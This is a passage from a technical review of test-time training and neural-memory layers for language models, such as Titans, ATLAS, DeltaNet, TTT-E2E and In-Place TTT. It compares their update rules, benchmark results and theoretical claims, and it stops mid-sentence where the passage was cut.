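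In an ablation study, the researchers removed or replaced one component at a time. On a long-context retrieval test, the full memory without attention scored 92.7 per cent. The score fell to 85.6 without forgetting, 87.1 without momentum and 85.3 with a linear memory, but only to 92.5 without the persistent vectors. In a separate test with memories of one to four layers, each added layer lowered perplexity but slowed training.

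The most widely quoted claim about Titans concerns BABILong, a benchmark that scatters facts through very long documents and asks questions that require combining them. A small MAC model outperformed both GPT-4 and a Llama model that had about 70 times as many parameters and a retrieval system. Behrouz and colleagues had fine-tuned it for the benchmark, whereas the large models were general-purpose and dated from 2024 or earlier. The result shows that a small model with a neural memory can learn this kind of task over long inputs, but it is weak evidence about how the memory would compare with attention in a general model of the same size.

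### An independent reimplementation

Behrouz and colleagues published Titans without code. When Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt it for *Titans Revisited* (2025), they could not tell from the original description whether the model should predict from every segment or only the last, whether MAC was a single block or a layer to stack, or how many attention heads it used. The original experiments also hadn't isolated the contribution of updating the memory at test time.

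The rebuilt models were small and processed short inputs, usually in segments of 32 to 128 tokens. In one test, the models filled in masked words in 128-token news articles. Accuracy was 5.51 per cent for MAC, 5.23 per cent without the neural memory and 5.58 per cent for a comparable transformer. On a film recommendation task, the memory raised the mean reciprocal rank, a measure of how high the correct film appears in a list, from 0.34 to 0.44, but a standard transformer reached 0.45. The memory recovered some of the performance lost by splitting the input into segments, but gave no clear advantage over a model that processed the whole input at once.

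Di Nepi and colleagues then tested learning during use more directly. They trained a model on 30 per cent of the news articles, froze the transformer around the memory, and kept updating only the memory's weights with the associative loss. Over 50 passes through the data, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly got worse. They concluded that memory updates alone were "insufficient for meaningful test-time learning". They suggest that the frozen projections into keys and values may no longer have matched the memory as it changed. Interference or limited capacity could also be responsible.

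The outer loop prepares a Titans memory to store one sequence and help with the rest of that sequence. The frozen test instead measured lasting improvement at predicting masked words across a whole collection of articles. A memory could fail this test and still recall well within a sequence. But the failure is evidence against the idea that leaving such a memory running would, by itself, make a model steadily better at its task.

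A second independent comparison comes from world models, which predict how an environment will look after an agent's next actions. In *On Memory*, Laird and Clark (2025) tested four ways of storing past observations in a simulated maze. mLSTM, a matrix memory with input and forget gates, recalled earlier scenes better than their Titans-style memory, which omitted momentum and the term that shrinks old weights. The result is therefore little evidence about the full Titans design, but it shows that storing information in a trained network is not automatically better than storing it in a simpler matrix.

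### Other losses and forgetting rules

*It's All Connected* (Behrouz et al.) presents Miras, a framework that describes a memory by four choices: its structure, its inner loss, its rule for keeping old content and the algorithm that updates it. Titans uses a feed-forward network, a squared loss, a squared penalty on the size of the memory's weights and on changes to them, and gradient descent with momentum. Most earlier recurrent layers use a similar loss but differ from Titans in structure or algorithm.

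Miras treats each update as a compromise. The new weights should fit the latest key and value, but a retention term penalises moving far from the old weights and, in some designs, large weights. In this view, the update retains some old content less strongly rather than actively erasing it, so Behrouz and colleagues prefer "retention gate" to "forget gate".

They built three new memories by changing the loss or the retention term. All three use ordinary gradient descent without momentum.

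- Yaad limits the effect of outliers. With a squared loss, a token with ten times the error makes a write ten times as strong. Yaad uses the squared loss for small errors, but above a threshold the write stops growing with the error.
- Moneta replaces the square in the loss with another power and measures the size of the weights differently.
- Memora passes the weights through a softmax, which keeps them positive with a fixed sum, so the memory can't grow without limit.

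Behrouz and colleagues report that the three have different strengths, and that some versions outperform transformers in language modelling and recall. Yaad's limit is perhaps the most interesting change for a memory that runs on untrusted text, because in Titans one very unusual token can disturb a lot of stored content.

### Writing a window of tokens at once

Titans computes each new gradient from the current token alone. In ATLAS, a later design from Google Research, the update also covers the tokens just before it. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, call this the Omega rule. At token t, the memory takes a step to reduce

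Σ γ_i ‖M(k_i) − v_i‖², summed over the last c tokens

where c is the length of the window and γ_i is a weight between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. With c = 1, this is the ordinary update. A γ_i near 0 leaves an irrelevant token out.

In the two-token example, the layer could not correct its answer for A after writing B. With the Omega rule, the next update can reduce A's new error as long as A is still in the window. Momentum also carries the influence of earlier tokens forward, but it reuses their old gradients, which don't reflect later changes to the stored answers. The Omega rule requires the layer to keep the keys and values of the whole window. In parallel training, the layer also computes all errors in a chunk using the weights from the start of that chunk, so corrections may be delayed.

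ATLAS increases the capacity of a linear memory by adding products of a key's entries to the key. For example, a key (a, b) can become (1, a, b, a², ab, b²), which raises the limit on independent keys from two to six. The original key stays the same length, but the memory matrix has to be wider. Behrouz and colleagues also prove that a network with two or more layers can store more pairs than a single matrix. Both results describe what the weights could store at best, and a single pass of gradient steps may store less.

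The third change is the Muon optimiser, which LaCT also uses. ATLAS reports "+80% accuracy" on BABILong at ten million tokens, an improvement on Titans. Behrouz and colleagues call this kind of learning "test time memorization" instead of test-time training, because it typically carries no skill or knowledge over to a new context once the memory is cleared.

### Blocks that update at different speeds

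*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea from one memory to the whole model. It describes a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own stream of information and its own update frequency. A Titans memory is a fast level that learns from tokens, and ordinary training is a slow level that learns from a large body of text. There could be many levels in between.

The Continuum Memory System updates different blocks of the network at different frequencies. The Hope architecture combines this system with a self-modifying version of Titans. *Nested Learning* reports that Hope improves continual learning and reasoning over long contexts while remaining competitive as a general language model.

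How often a block updates affects how long it keeps information. Suppose each update removes 1 per cent of a block's old content. After 69 updates, about half of what was written at the start is left. That takes about 1,100 tokens if the block updates every 16 tokens, and about 283,000 if it updates every 4,096. These numbers are illustrative, not Hope's settings. A slow block could keep information for much longer, but it would also be slow to take in anything new. *Nested Learning* treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to store more. Changing the update frequency changes how soon this happens but doesn't remove the limit.

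The middle levels also blur the distinction between fast and slow weights. Whoever runs the system decides whether a block that changes every few thousand tokens should return to its starting values after a session.

*Federated Nested Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training across many devices, each with its own private text. During use, a simplified Titans memory without momentum learns from the current sequence. During training, each device adjusts small adapters that control how the memory writes and reads, and a server averages the adapters. The devices therefore share a way of memorising, while the memory itself stays on each device and starts from zero for every sequence.

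### Writing first, reading later

Titans alternates between writing to memory and reading from it throughout the sequence. *MoNe* (Modular Neural Memory; Cho, Chae and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research, 2026) separates writing and reading into two phases. It attaches the memory to an existing transformer whose own weights stay frozen.

In the writing phase, the model reads a document in segments of 512 tokens. Each of its 24 layers has its own memory network, which takes a gradient step after every segment. MoNe uses LaCT's inner loss and, like LaCT, rescales the weights after each update. It has momentum but no separate forgetting gate, so old content fades as new writes are added and the rescaling shrinks all the weights. Each memory learns only from activations in its own layer, so the update needs no backward pass through the rest of the network.

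In the reading phase, the model receives only the question. In every layer, the question's tokens query the memory, and its outputs become extra keys and values for attention. The memory does not change during this phase, so the model can use the same fast weights for many questions about one document, and one question can't affect the answer to the next. The model can also resume writing to the memory if the document grows.

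Cho and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters and a window of 32,000 tokens. They compared MoNe with putting the whole text in the prompt and with retrieving short passages from it. At 128,000 tokens, far beyond the window, the scores were:

| Method | One hidden item | One of four hidden items | Three most frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in prompt | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
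| Retrieved passages | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| MoNe | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

MoNe's peak memory use was 1.41 gigabytes, compared with 7.07 when the full text was in the prompt, and total computation fell by about 81 per cent. It needed a neural memory in every layer. With memories in only the last eight layers, the score for one of four hidden items dropped from 0.94 to 0.02.

Before testing MoNe, Cho and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and the settings of the memory update on 210,000 examples of the same three tasks, with texts of up to 4,000 tokens. The transformer's own weights stayed frozen, and the other two methods used the model without that training. The experiment shows that a trained memory can handle texts 32 times longer than those it trained on, but not that MoNe would be better on ordinary documents or conversations, which Cho and colleagues leave for future work. The tasks are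 also artificial, and two of them require the memory to keep only one or a few short items from a long text.

MoNe and *Titans Revisited* both froze the surrounding transformer but got very different results, probably because their memories had different tasks and training had prepared them differently. MoNe's adapters had learned to produce keys and values that the model could use to answer questions about one text. *Titans Revisited* tried to improve general word prediction with a memory that learned through its own associative loss. Results in the toy experiment by Tandon and colleagues also depended on the outer loop.

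## Is a test-time training layer another form of attention?

Fast weights hold content from the current text, as a KV cache does. If they only compress what a KV cache would store, they are a form of working memory. They are closer to trained weights if the gradient steps learn something that a cache can't provide. This distinction affects whether these memories should be classified as notes or as weights.

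Researchers who build test-time training layers often describe them as compressed caches. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the inner loop as compressing a growing KV cache into a fixed-size memory. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) likewise says that attention uses the cached keys and values without loss, while the inner model compresses them. A short proof makes the relation exact for the simplest layers.

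### Linear attention as gradient descent

Linear attention is attention without the softmax, the function that turns match scores into shares. The layer multiplies each stored value by the dot product of its key with the query, and adds up the results:

z = Σ v_s (k_s · q) = (Σ v_s k_sᵀ) q

As the second form shows, this takes little compute and memory because the layer can keep a running sum of the outer products in one matrix and discard the individual keys and values.

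Sun and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a test-time training layer gives exactly the same outputs as linear attention if the inner model is a matrix W, its initial value W0 is zero, the learning rate η is 1/2, and the layer uses batch gradient descent, which computes every token's gradient at W0 rather than at the current weights. At W = 0, the gradient 2(Wk − v)kᵀ equals −2vkᵀ, so a step with η = 1/2 adds vkᵀ. After t tokens the matrix is Σ v_s k_sᵀ, and multiplying it by the query gives the linear attention output.

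The earlier mini-batch with tokens A and B followed this rule, so the matrix [[3, 0], [2.2, 1.6]] returned (1.8, 2.6) for B's key instead of B's value, (0, 2). In attention terms, the query has a score of 1 with B and 0.6 with A, so the layer returns B's value plus 0.6 times A's value.

Ordinary attention also mixes the two values, but a longer query can put more of the weight on B. With a query ten times as long, the scores become 10 and 6, the softmax gives B 98 per cent of the weight, and the answer is about (0.05, 1.98). In linear attention, the same change only multiplies the wrong answer by ten.

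*Switching Linear Attention* (2026) summarises a framework called test-time regression, which treats all these layers as ways of fitting a function to the keys and values seen so far. In this framework, linear attention is a regression that ignores correlations between keys. An exact least-squares fit multiplies Σ v_s k_sᵀ by the inverse of Σ k_s k_sᵀ. For A and B, that gives [[3, −2.25], [1, 1.75]], the matrix that returns both values correctly.

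### Ordinary attention as a learner

Theorem 2 of Sun and colleagues brings ordinary attention into the same family. It uses the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a statistical method that stores its training examples and predicts by averaging them, giving more weight to examples similar to the new input. If the similarity between a stored key and a query is e raised to their dot product, the prediction is

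f(q) = Σ e^(k_s · q) v_s / Σ e^(k_s · q)

In softmax attention, the learner is nonparametric. It keeps the data instead of fitting a fixed set of weights, so its training step adds to the KV cache.

In this broad sense a KV cache also "trains" on the sequence, so the term alone doesn't distinguish learning from storage. The practical difference is that a cache keeps each key-value pair separately, while a matrix of limited capacity keeps only their sum.

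### The delta rule and Gated DeltaNet

*One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out that linear attention writes each key-value pair without checking what the memory already returns for the key. If token A occurs twice, the memory returns (6, 2) for its key instead of (3, 1). If a later token assigns a new value to A's key, the memory returns the sum of the old and new values.

The delta rule, an older learning rule from Widrow and Hoff, is the token-by-token update from the two-token example, with a factor β that sets the strength of the write:

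W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

With β = 1, repeating A changes nothing, and a new value for A's key replaces the old one. The rule is online gradient descent because it computes each gradient at the current weights rather than at W0.

DeltaNet is a layer built on this rule. Rearranging the update gives W(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ, where W is the old matrix and I is the identity matrix. W appears only in a multiplication, which makes exact parallel computation possible. Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting gate like the one in Titans. Behrouz and colleagues show that the Titans memory reduces to Gated DeltaNet if it is a single matrix and has no momentum.

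Such layers also appear in architectures described as attention. The Kimi team published Kimi Linear in 2025 as "an expressive, efficient attention architecture", and *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* lists it among the recent designs that build on DeltaNet. A model with these layers already has fast weights, since a gradient step rewrites a matrix at every token.

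### Evidence against the memory interpretation

It was known in 2024 that a test-time training layer whose inner model is a single matrix can be equivalent to linear attention. In the 2026 paper on KV binding, Liu, Elflein and colleagues claim that layers with neural-network inner models are also a form of linear attention, and that it is misleading to describe them as memories that store and retrieve pairs. They support this with four observations from two designs, LaCT and an image classifier with fast weights called ViTTT.

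When Liu and colleagues gave trained LaCT models more inner gradient steps per update, the inner loss usually fell, so the memory fitted its keys and values better. But the models got worse at predicting text and at novel view synthesis (drawing a scene from a new camera position).

They also trained models whose inner loop used gradient ascent, which deliberately worsens the fit, and models that read from the memory with the key instead of the query. Performance barely changed. The table shows these results and those of two simplified versions from the same paper. Lower perplexity is better, as are higher image quality and accuracy.

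| Version | LaCT, text (perplexity) | LaCT, new views (image quality, dB) | ViTTT (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |
| Only the last layer of the inner model updates | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

Finally, when plotted, the queries and keys in a trained LaCT model formed two clearly separate groups. The inner model is trained on keys, so the queries it receives are unlike its training inputs. Liu and colleagues consider this mismatch incompatible with reliable retrieval.

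The gradient-ascent result is the most striking, but it is weak evidence about whether the memory stores key-value associations. Both designs use the inner loss −f(k)·v, and reversing the gradient of this loss has the same effect as replacing v with −v. Liu and colleagues explain that the outer loop can cancel this by flipping the sign of the projection that produces the values. The memory then still binds keys to values, with the signs reversed.

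With the squared loss of TTT-Linear and Titans, the sign would not cancel. Suppose a linear memory starts at zero and sees token A three times, with β = 1. Under gradient descent, querying the memory with A's key returns A's value after every step. Under gradient ascent, it returns −1, then −3, then −7 times the value, because each step increases the error. The experiment covered neither TTT-Linear nor Titans.

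Liu and colleagues also give a second explanation for the result on extra steps. The outer loop trained the keys, values and later layers to work with a particular number of steps, so taking more steps at inference produces outputs that the rest of the network never learned to use. The result does show that a low inner loss is a poor measure of a useful memory, but a model trained with several steps might still benefit from them.

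Replacing the query with the key is harder to reconcile with retrieval. A linear memory read this way returns Σ v_s (k_s · k_t), so it can still retrieve from earlier tokens whose keys resemble the current token's key, but a token can't be stored under one key and search with a different one. The models did just as well without separate queries, which suggests that they made little use of them on these tasks. However, none of the tasks measured recall of a particular item, and LaCT's language model has sliding-window attention to handle recent text. A retrieval test such as needle-in-a-haystack would be more informative.

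### What the theorems prove

Liu and colleagues consider inner models of the form f(x) = Wφ(x), where W is the last matrix, with no bias term, and φ stands for all the layers before it. One gradient step on a key k adds an outer product to W. If the layer then reads with a query q, the output is

o = (W_t + g φ_t(k)ᵀ) φ_{t+1}(q)

where g is the learning rate times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the inner model's output. This has the form of linear attention, with φ_t(k) as the key, g as the value and φ_{t+1}(q) as the query. Repeating the step adds one such product per token, and momentum only rescales the values.

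In the two-token example, B's effective value under the delta rule is its correction, (−1.8, 1.4), rather than its original value, (0, 2). A query with A's key then returns A's value plus 0.6 times that correction, which is (1.92, 1.84), as before. So the delta rule is linear attention over corrections, and each correction depends on everything in the memory when the token arrived.

In ordinary linear attention, a token's key and value depend only on its own vector and the slow weights. In a deep inner model, φ changes with each update, so the effective keys and queries also depend on earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that these nested dependencies prevent a simple weighted sum over the history and rule out their parallel method. The theorems therefore establish a common form, but with a deep inner model, much of the computation goes into producing the formula's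 keys and values.

The proofs require a linear last layer and cover LaCT. Liu and colleagues derive a similar form for ViTTT and expect the result to extend to Titans and ATLAS, but they did not test either. The theorem as stated does not cover TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP in the form that Sun and colleagues tested, because both apply layer normalisation, which is nonlinear, after the last matrix.

The stronger evidence for the linear-attention view comes from Liu and colleagues, who simplified LaCT one step at a time. Updating only the last layer, which leaves φ fixed during inference, gave the best result on all three tasks. They then replaced the neural network with a single matrix and dropped the per-token learning rates and momentum. Perplexity stayed between 15.97 and 16.23 through these steps, still better than the original. Only the last step, removing the Muon-style treatment of the gradients,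 clearly hurt the language model. Plain linear attention had a perplexity 0.37 higher than the original and 0.87 higher than the best version.

Rewriting the deeper fast weights did not help this 760-million-parameter model, and it made the layer slower. With a fixed φ and no weight normalisation, the layer could process a sequence in parallel, and the whole model trained 1.19 times as fast.

*Online Neural Space Time Memory for Dynamic Novel View Synthesis* (2026) briefly describes the paper's analysis as orthogonal to its own work and notes that the paper's scene experiments used static scenes and a single chunk update. A single update is close to the setting of Theorem 1, because the layer takes every gradient at W0 and no earlier update has changed φ. The newer system uses a squared loss and updates its memory 60 times over a 1,800-frame video. LaCT's language model uses chunks of at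 least 2,048 tokens, so it makes at most 16 updates in 32,000 tokens. It is not yet known how well the simplified versions would perform over hundreds of dependent updates.

### Deep memories and dependent steps

The simple equivalence doesn't hold for a deep inner model that updates all its layers, but training such a model with one step per token is difficult. *Modular TTT* (2026) found that deeper fast-weight memories did no better than shallow ones and offers an explanation. Suppose a memory multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function because both have a product of 1. If the gradient with respect to the product is 0.1 and the learning rate is 1, one step changes the first product from 1 to 0.81 and the second from 1 to about −9. The outer loop therefore has to find weights that both compute a good function and respond well to updates.

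In the Titans experiments, however, each added memory layer lowered perplexity. *DeltaTTT* (2026) describes the negative finding as specific to the one-step setting *Modular TTT* used.

A layer that takes several dependent steps can still be a linear recurrence. When the inner model is a single matrix trained with the squared loss, each step multiplies the old matrix and adds a term, so any number of steps combine into one operation of the same kind. Steps on a nonlinear inner model do not combine in this way.

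### The claim to exceed TC0

Behrouz and colleagues base a theoretical claim on this difference. Theorem 4.1 of *Titans* states that Titans can solve problems outside a class called TC0, whereas transformers, DeltaNet and recurrent models with diagonal linear updates can't. *M²RNN* (2026) defines TC0 as the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means that the number of consecutive operations does not grow with the input.

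The practical concern is state tracking, such as working out where each of five cups ends up after a long series of swaps. Complexity theorists generally believe this problem lies outside TC0. Tracking chess moves and evaluating programs are at least as hard, according to *M²RNN*, which also cites a proof that transformers without a written chain of thought stay within TC0.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) supports the idea that nonlinear recurrence adds power. It proves that a recurrent network with a one-layer MLP as its update can simulate any Turing machine, if its numerical precision can grow with the input. In the proof, however, the update can be chosen freely, whereas a Titans memory can only take gradient steps on its associative loss. Titans also computes linearly within each chunk, so the number of nonlinear steps grows only with the number of chunks. The planned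 experiments in *Titans* cover language, retrieval, DNA and time series, but not state tracking.

The comparison with DeltaNet also depends on details of the delta rule. With β = 1, a key of (1, −1) and a value of (0, 0), the update turns [[3, 0], [1, 0]] into [[0, 3], [0, 1]], which swaps the two columns. With five columns, a linear memory could follow the five cups exactly, using one write per swap. A layer that scales its keys to length 1 and keeps β at or below 1 can't make this swap, so these restrictions, and not just linear recurrence, limit DeltaNet.

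Any extra power from nonlinear steps also depends on a long chain of steps that a chip can't shorten, so it conflicts with speed. Loo and colleagues describe methods that solve for a whole nonlinear sequence by repeatedly refining a guess, one of which has been used to train recurrent networks with 7 billion parameters. ParaTTT itself normally stops after two rounds of this when it reads a prompt. Judging from the mechanism, stopping that early gives up much of the sequential depth that the TC0 argument relies on.

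## What changes when ordinary weights are updated during inference?

The memories described so far are separate modules, each trained with its own loss to return a value when given a key. Other methods update weights that the network already uses to process every token. Some of them use the network's original training loss, the error in predicting the next token. Dynamic evaluation did this in 2010, and Tandon and colleagues revived the idea for long contexts in a method called TTT-E2E. E2E stands for "end-to-end", because the inner loop reduces the final prediction error of the whole network.

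### TTT-E2E step by step

The method starts from a transformer whose attention layers cover only the latest 8,000 tokens. The model handles a long text as follows:

1. It reads 1,000 tokens with its current weights and predicts each one from the text before it.
2. It averages the prediction losses and computes the gradient, working backwards from the output through the last quarter of the network's blocks.
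3. It takes one gradient step on the MLP layers in those blocks. The attention layers, normalisation layers and embeddings stay fixed.
4. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the updated weights.

This memory has no keys, values or queries of its own. The model writes to it by training on the text and reads from it by running. Like TTT-Linear, it has no forgetting gate. Once the model has generated 1,000 tokens, it trains on those too, so its own output also changes its weights.

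As in LaCT, sliding-window attention connects the tokens within a chunk, so the window must be at least as long as the chunk. Larger chunks clearly worsened the loss, while smaller ones were unstable and left the chips underused.

As in the toy model without attention, the outer loop trains the starting weights W0 so that the loss is low when the updates are running. Updating the attention, normalisation or embedding layers in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve knowledge learned in pre-training. Tandon and colleagues shrank the MLPs throughout the network to keep the total parameter count the same.

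The number of updated layers determines how much the model can store. In a 760-million-parameter model with 24 layers, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention as the context grew. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve gave about the same result. Updating a few large MLPs takes less compute than updating small parts of every block, because a gradient has to pass through all the upper blocks to reach a lower one. The final design has 88 million fast weights, compared with 18 million in a version that updated every block, and it processes text about twice as fast.

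### Context length, speed and exact retrieval

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. On books with contexts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E kept about the same small advantage in loss over full attention. Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and a LaCT-style layer all fell further behind full attention as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, the updates took the sliding-window transformer from the highest loss of all the models to the lowest.

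Most of the advantage over full attention came from early tokens, and it was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so it is not straightforward evidence of better memory. Before the first update, the two models perform the same computation and differ only in their trained weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that W0 does better because it only has to suit the next chunk, whereas an ordinary model's weights have to suit every later part of the text. The comparison with the sliding-window model is better evidence that the updates store something useful.

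Reading a prompt of 128,000 tokens was 2.7 times as fast as with full attention on an H100 chip, because the computation per token doesn't grow with the context. The fast weights are ordinary MLP layers, so the method can run on standard software. Training was 1.2 times as fast as with full attention at 128,000 tokens but 3.4 times slower at 8,000, where most pre-training takes place. One reason for the slowdown is that the fast attention software the researchers used can't compute gradients of gradients.

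The method did poorly when the model had to find one exact item in a long text. Tandon and colleagues used three needle-in-a-haystack tasks, in which the hidden item was a pass key, a number or a long random identifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent at two context lengths:

| 3B model | Pass key, 16K | Pass key, 128K | Number, 16K | Number, 128K | Identifier, 16K | Identifier, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
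| Full attention | 100 | 99 | 100 | 86 | 64 | 64 |
| Sliding window only | 50 | 7 | 43 | 5 | 41 | 5 |
| LaCT-style layer | 43 | 1 | 43 | 5 | 34 | 4 |
| TTT-E2E | 46 | 6 | 43 | 5 | 44 | 3 |

The updates added almost nothing to what the window could already do. A window of 8,000 tokens covers half of a 16,000-token text and about 6 per cent of a 128,000-token one, and the scores were close to these proportions. The model probably found the item when the window contained it and rarely otherwise. Tandon and colleagues attribute the failures to compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant. The chunked update probably contributes, because a step averaged over 1,000 tokens strengthens patterns that recur throughout the chunk, while a number that occurs once has little influence. The choice of loss can't be the whole explanation, since the LaCT-style layer learns key-value pairs and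 did no better.

### In-Place TTT

TTT-E2E requires a model trained for it from the start, but *In-Place Test-Time Training*, from ByteDance and Peking University, adapts existing models. An MLP block in a modern transformer has three matrices. Two of them, W_gate and W_up, turn the token's vector h into a longer vector of features, z = φ(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h), where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The third, W_down, turns the features into the block's output. In-Place TTT changes only W_down, and only in every sixth layer. *Select-TTT* (2026), a follow-up, therefore classes W_gate and W_up as slow weights.

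For each chunk, the layer first computes its outputs with the current W_down and then updates it:

W_down ← W_down + η Σ v_t z_tᵀ, summed over the tokens t in the chunk

The features z_t are the key, and the value v_t is a learned mix of token embeddings that includes tokens after t. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor". The update stores the embedding of "Okafor" under the features of "Dr". When "Dr" appears in a later chunk, the layer adds some of that embedding to its output, which makes "Okafor" a more likely prediction. If the value came from the current token, as in a reconstruction loss, the layer would add some of the embedding of "Dr" instead. The paper proves a version of this for a single transformer block, assuming that different embeddings are nearly at right angles and that a repeated word produces similar features.

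In-Place TTT uses a target suited to next-token prediction, but it doesn't compute the gradient of the model's prediction error. It computes the update to W_down from only the layer's own features and the token embeddings. The update is a plain sum, so the chunks can be processed in parallel. At the end of each document, W_down returns to its pre-trained values.

The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a released model with a 32,000-token window. They trained it on about 20 billion more tokens at that length and about 15 billion at 128,000. The baseline received the same training without In-Place TTT. Average accuracy in per cent on the RULER benchmark was:

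| Context length | Baseline | In-Place TTT |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| 8K | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| 16K | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| 32K | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| 64K | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 128K | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| 256K | 41.7 | 43.9 |

The gain was largest at 64,000 tokens, at 4.4 points, and fell to 2.2 at the two longer lengths, although the paper describes the advantage as consistent and widening. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B-Base gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens. All these models kept full attention, so the scores measure what the updates add to a KV cache, not how well W_down could replace one.

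It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the updates. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers scaled down every update whose overall size exceeded 0.00001. That limit is tiny for a matrix with millions of entries, unless the learning rate was very large. The reported comparisons don't include the trained model with its updates switched off, so they don't separate the effect of the updates from the effect of training with them.

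*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* tested In-Place TTT with the same data, computation and layers as its own design and found no improvement over the released models. This conflicts with the original paper less than it seems to, because the result is an average over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, where the original gain was only about half a point, and the comparison is with the released model rather than one given the same extra training.

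The newer design, TTT-NTP, takes the target from the same layer's input vector at the next position, which already reflects the next token and everything before it. TTT-NTP improved four released models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on RULER, while their general knowledge and commonsense scores stayed about the same overall. At inference, it fits a single change to W_down using at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt, instead of adding up the writes chunk by chunk. It then applies the change, generates the answer and restores the original matrix. The researchers considered using the full next-token gradient but rejected it because it needed too much computation, was hard to run in parallel and was likely to affect too much of the network.

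### Training token-by-token updates in parallel

TTT-E2E can't use what it learns from a token until the chunk ends. Updating after every token would remove the delay, but training would again have to proceed one token at a time. *GradLev* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a way around this.

Take a matrix W that turns an input x_i into an output at token i, and let g_i be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to that output. Liu and Liu's term for g_i is a costate. Without forgetting, the weights at token t are

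W_t = W0 − Σ η_i g_i x_iᵀ, summed over all earlier tokens i

This running sum would give the weights for every position at once if all the costates were known in advance, so GradLev trains a second network to estimate them. The main model uses the estimates to compute its weights and predictions for the whole sequence, then works backwards to find the costates that those weights produce. An extra loss trains the second network to match these costates. During inference, GradLev discards the second network, and the main model takes real gradient steps one token at a time. GradLev learns its estimates, whereas ParaTTT starts them at zero and refines them.

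Liu and Liu prove that if the guesses match exactly, the parallel computation gives the same weights as the sequential one. The guarantee doesn't extend to near matches, because a small error early in the sequence can grow. GradLev also leaves out the gradients of gradients that TTT-E2E uses to prepare W0, so training takes less compute but is less direct.

In a small study they call preliminary, Liu and Liu trained a 300-million-parameter model with a context of 1,024 tokens and updated only its final MLP. The loss was 2.5733 without updates, 2.5726 with updates every 256 tokens and 2.5707 with GradLev. Average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 50.77 to 50.99 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of −0.42 to 0.86 points. The training method therefore works on one layer, but its benefit is slight at most.

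### Session adapters

A system can also leave the model's original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter on incoming text. The adapter replaces a weight matrix Θ with Θ + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than Θ. B starts at zero, so at first the adapter has no effect. With a session adapter, the system updates B and A until the session ends, then deletes them, which restores the original model exactly. Saving B and A gives a snapshot of the adapter.

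*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind called TLM. It adapts to a collection of questions from one field, but the update would be the same for a single conversation. TLM has no answers to learn from, so it trains the adapter to predict the text of the questions. It skips questions with a perplexity below about 20, which the model already predicts well, and gives the others more weight the higher their perplexity.

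Training on questions can improve answers if both depend on the weights in similar ways. A small training step on a question raises the probability of the correct answer when the gradients for the question and the answer point in broadly the same direction. This held in 98.75 per cent of the 400 batches of questions and answers that Hu and colleagues checked.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by word overlap with a reference answer. The online version is closer to a session adapter. The model answers questions as they arrive and updates the adapter once every 100 questions.

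| Field | No adapter | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

The online gains were much smaller in three of the four fields. The abstract claims gains of at least 20 per cent in every field, but Llama-2-13B gained only 16 per cent in finance. Word overlap also increases when an answer matches the reference's style, so part of the gain could come from wording instead of knowledge.

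### Why the loss matters

For a single matrix, a local write and a next-token gradient step have the same form. In-Place TTT adds a value times a key, and the formula in GradLev adds a costate times an input. But a reconstruction loss sets a target within one layer, regardless of how later layers use the result, while the costate is computed backwards through all those later layers and so depends on them.

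Updating a layer on a local loss can make the network's output worse, because the update ignores the later layers. Consider a network whose first layer multiplies the input by a and whose second layer multiplies the result by b. Let the input be 1, a = 1, the correct output 5 and the learning rate 0.05. If a local loss gives the first layer a target of 3, one step raises a to 1.2, whatever b is. With b = 2, the output moves from 2 to 2.4, which is closer to 5. With b = −2, it moves from −2 to −2.4, which is further away. A step on the gradient of the final error would instead move a to 1.6 when b = 2 and to −0.4 when b = −2, improving the outputs to 3.2 and 0.8. Local updates can still work well, but only if the outer loop has trained the targets and the later layers to work together.

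A next-token step therefore changes the weights in whatever way makes the text more likely. That could be a name or a fact, but also a writing style, an answer format or an attitude that runs through the text. If the same weights support other behaviour, including what the model learned in safety training, that behaviour can change too. This is an argument from mechanism, and it depends on which weights the method updates as well as on the loss:

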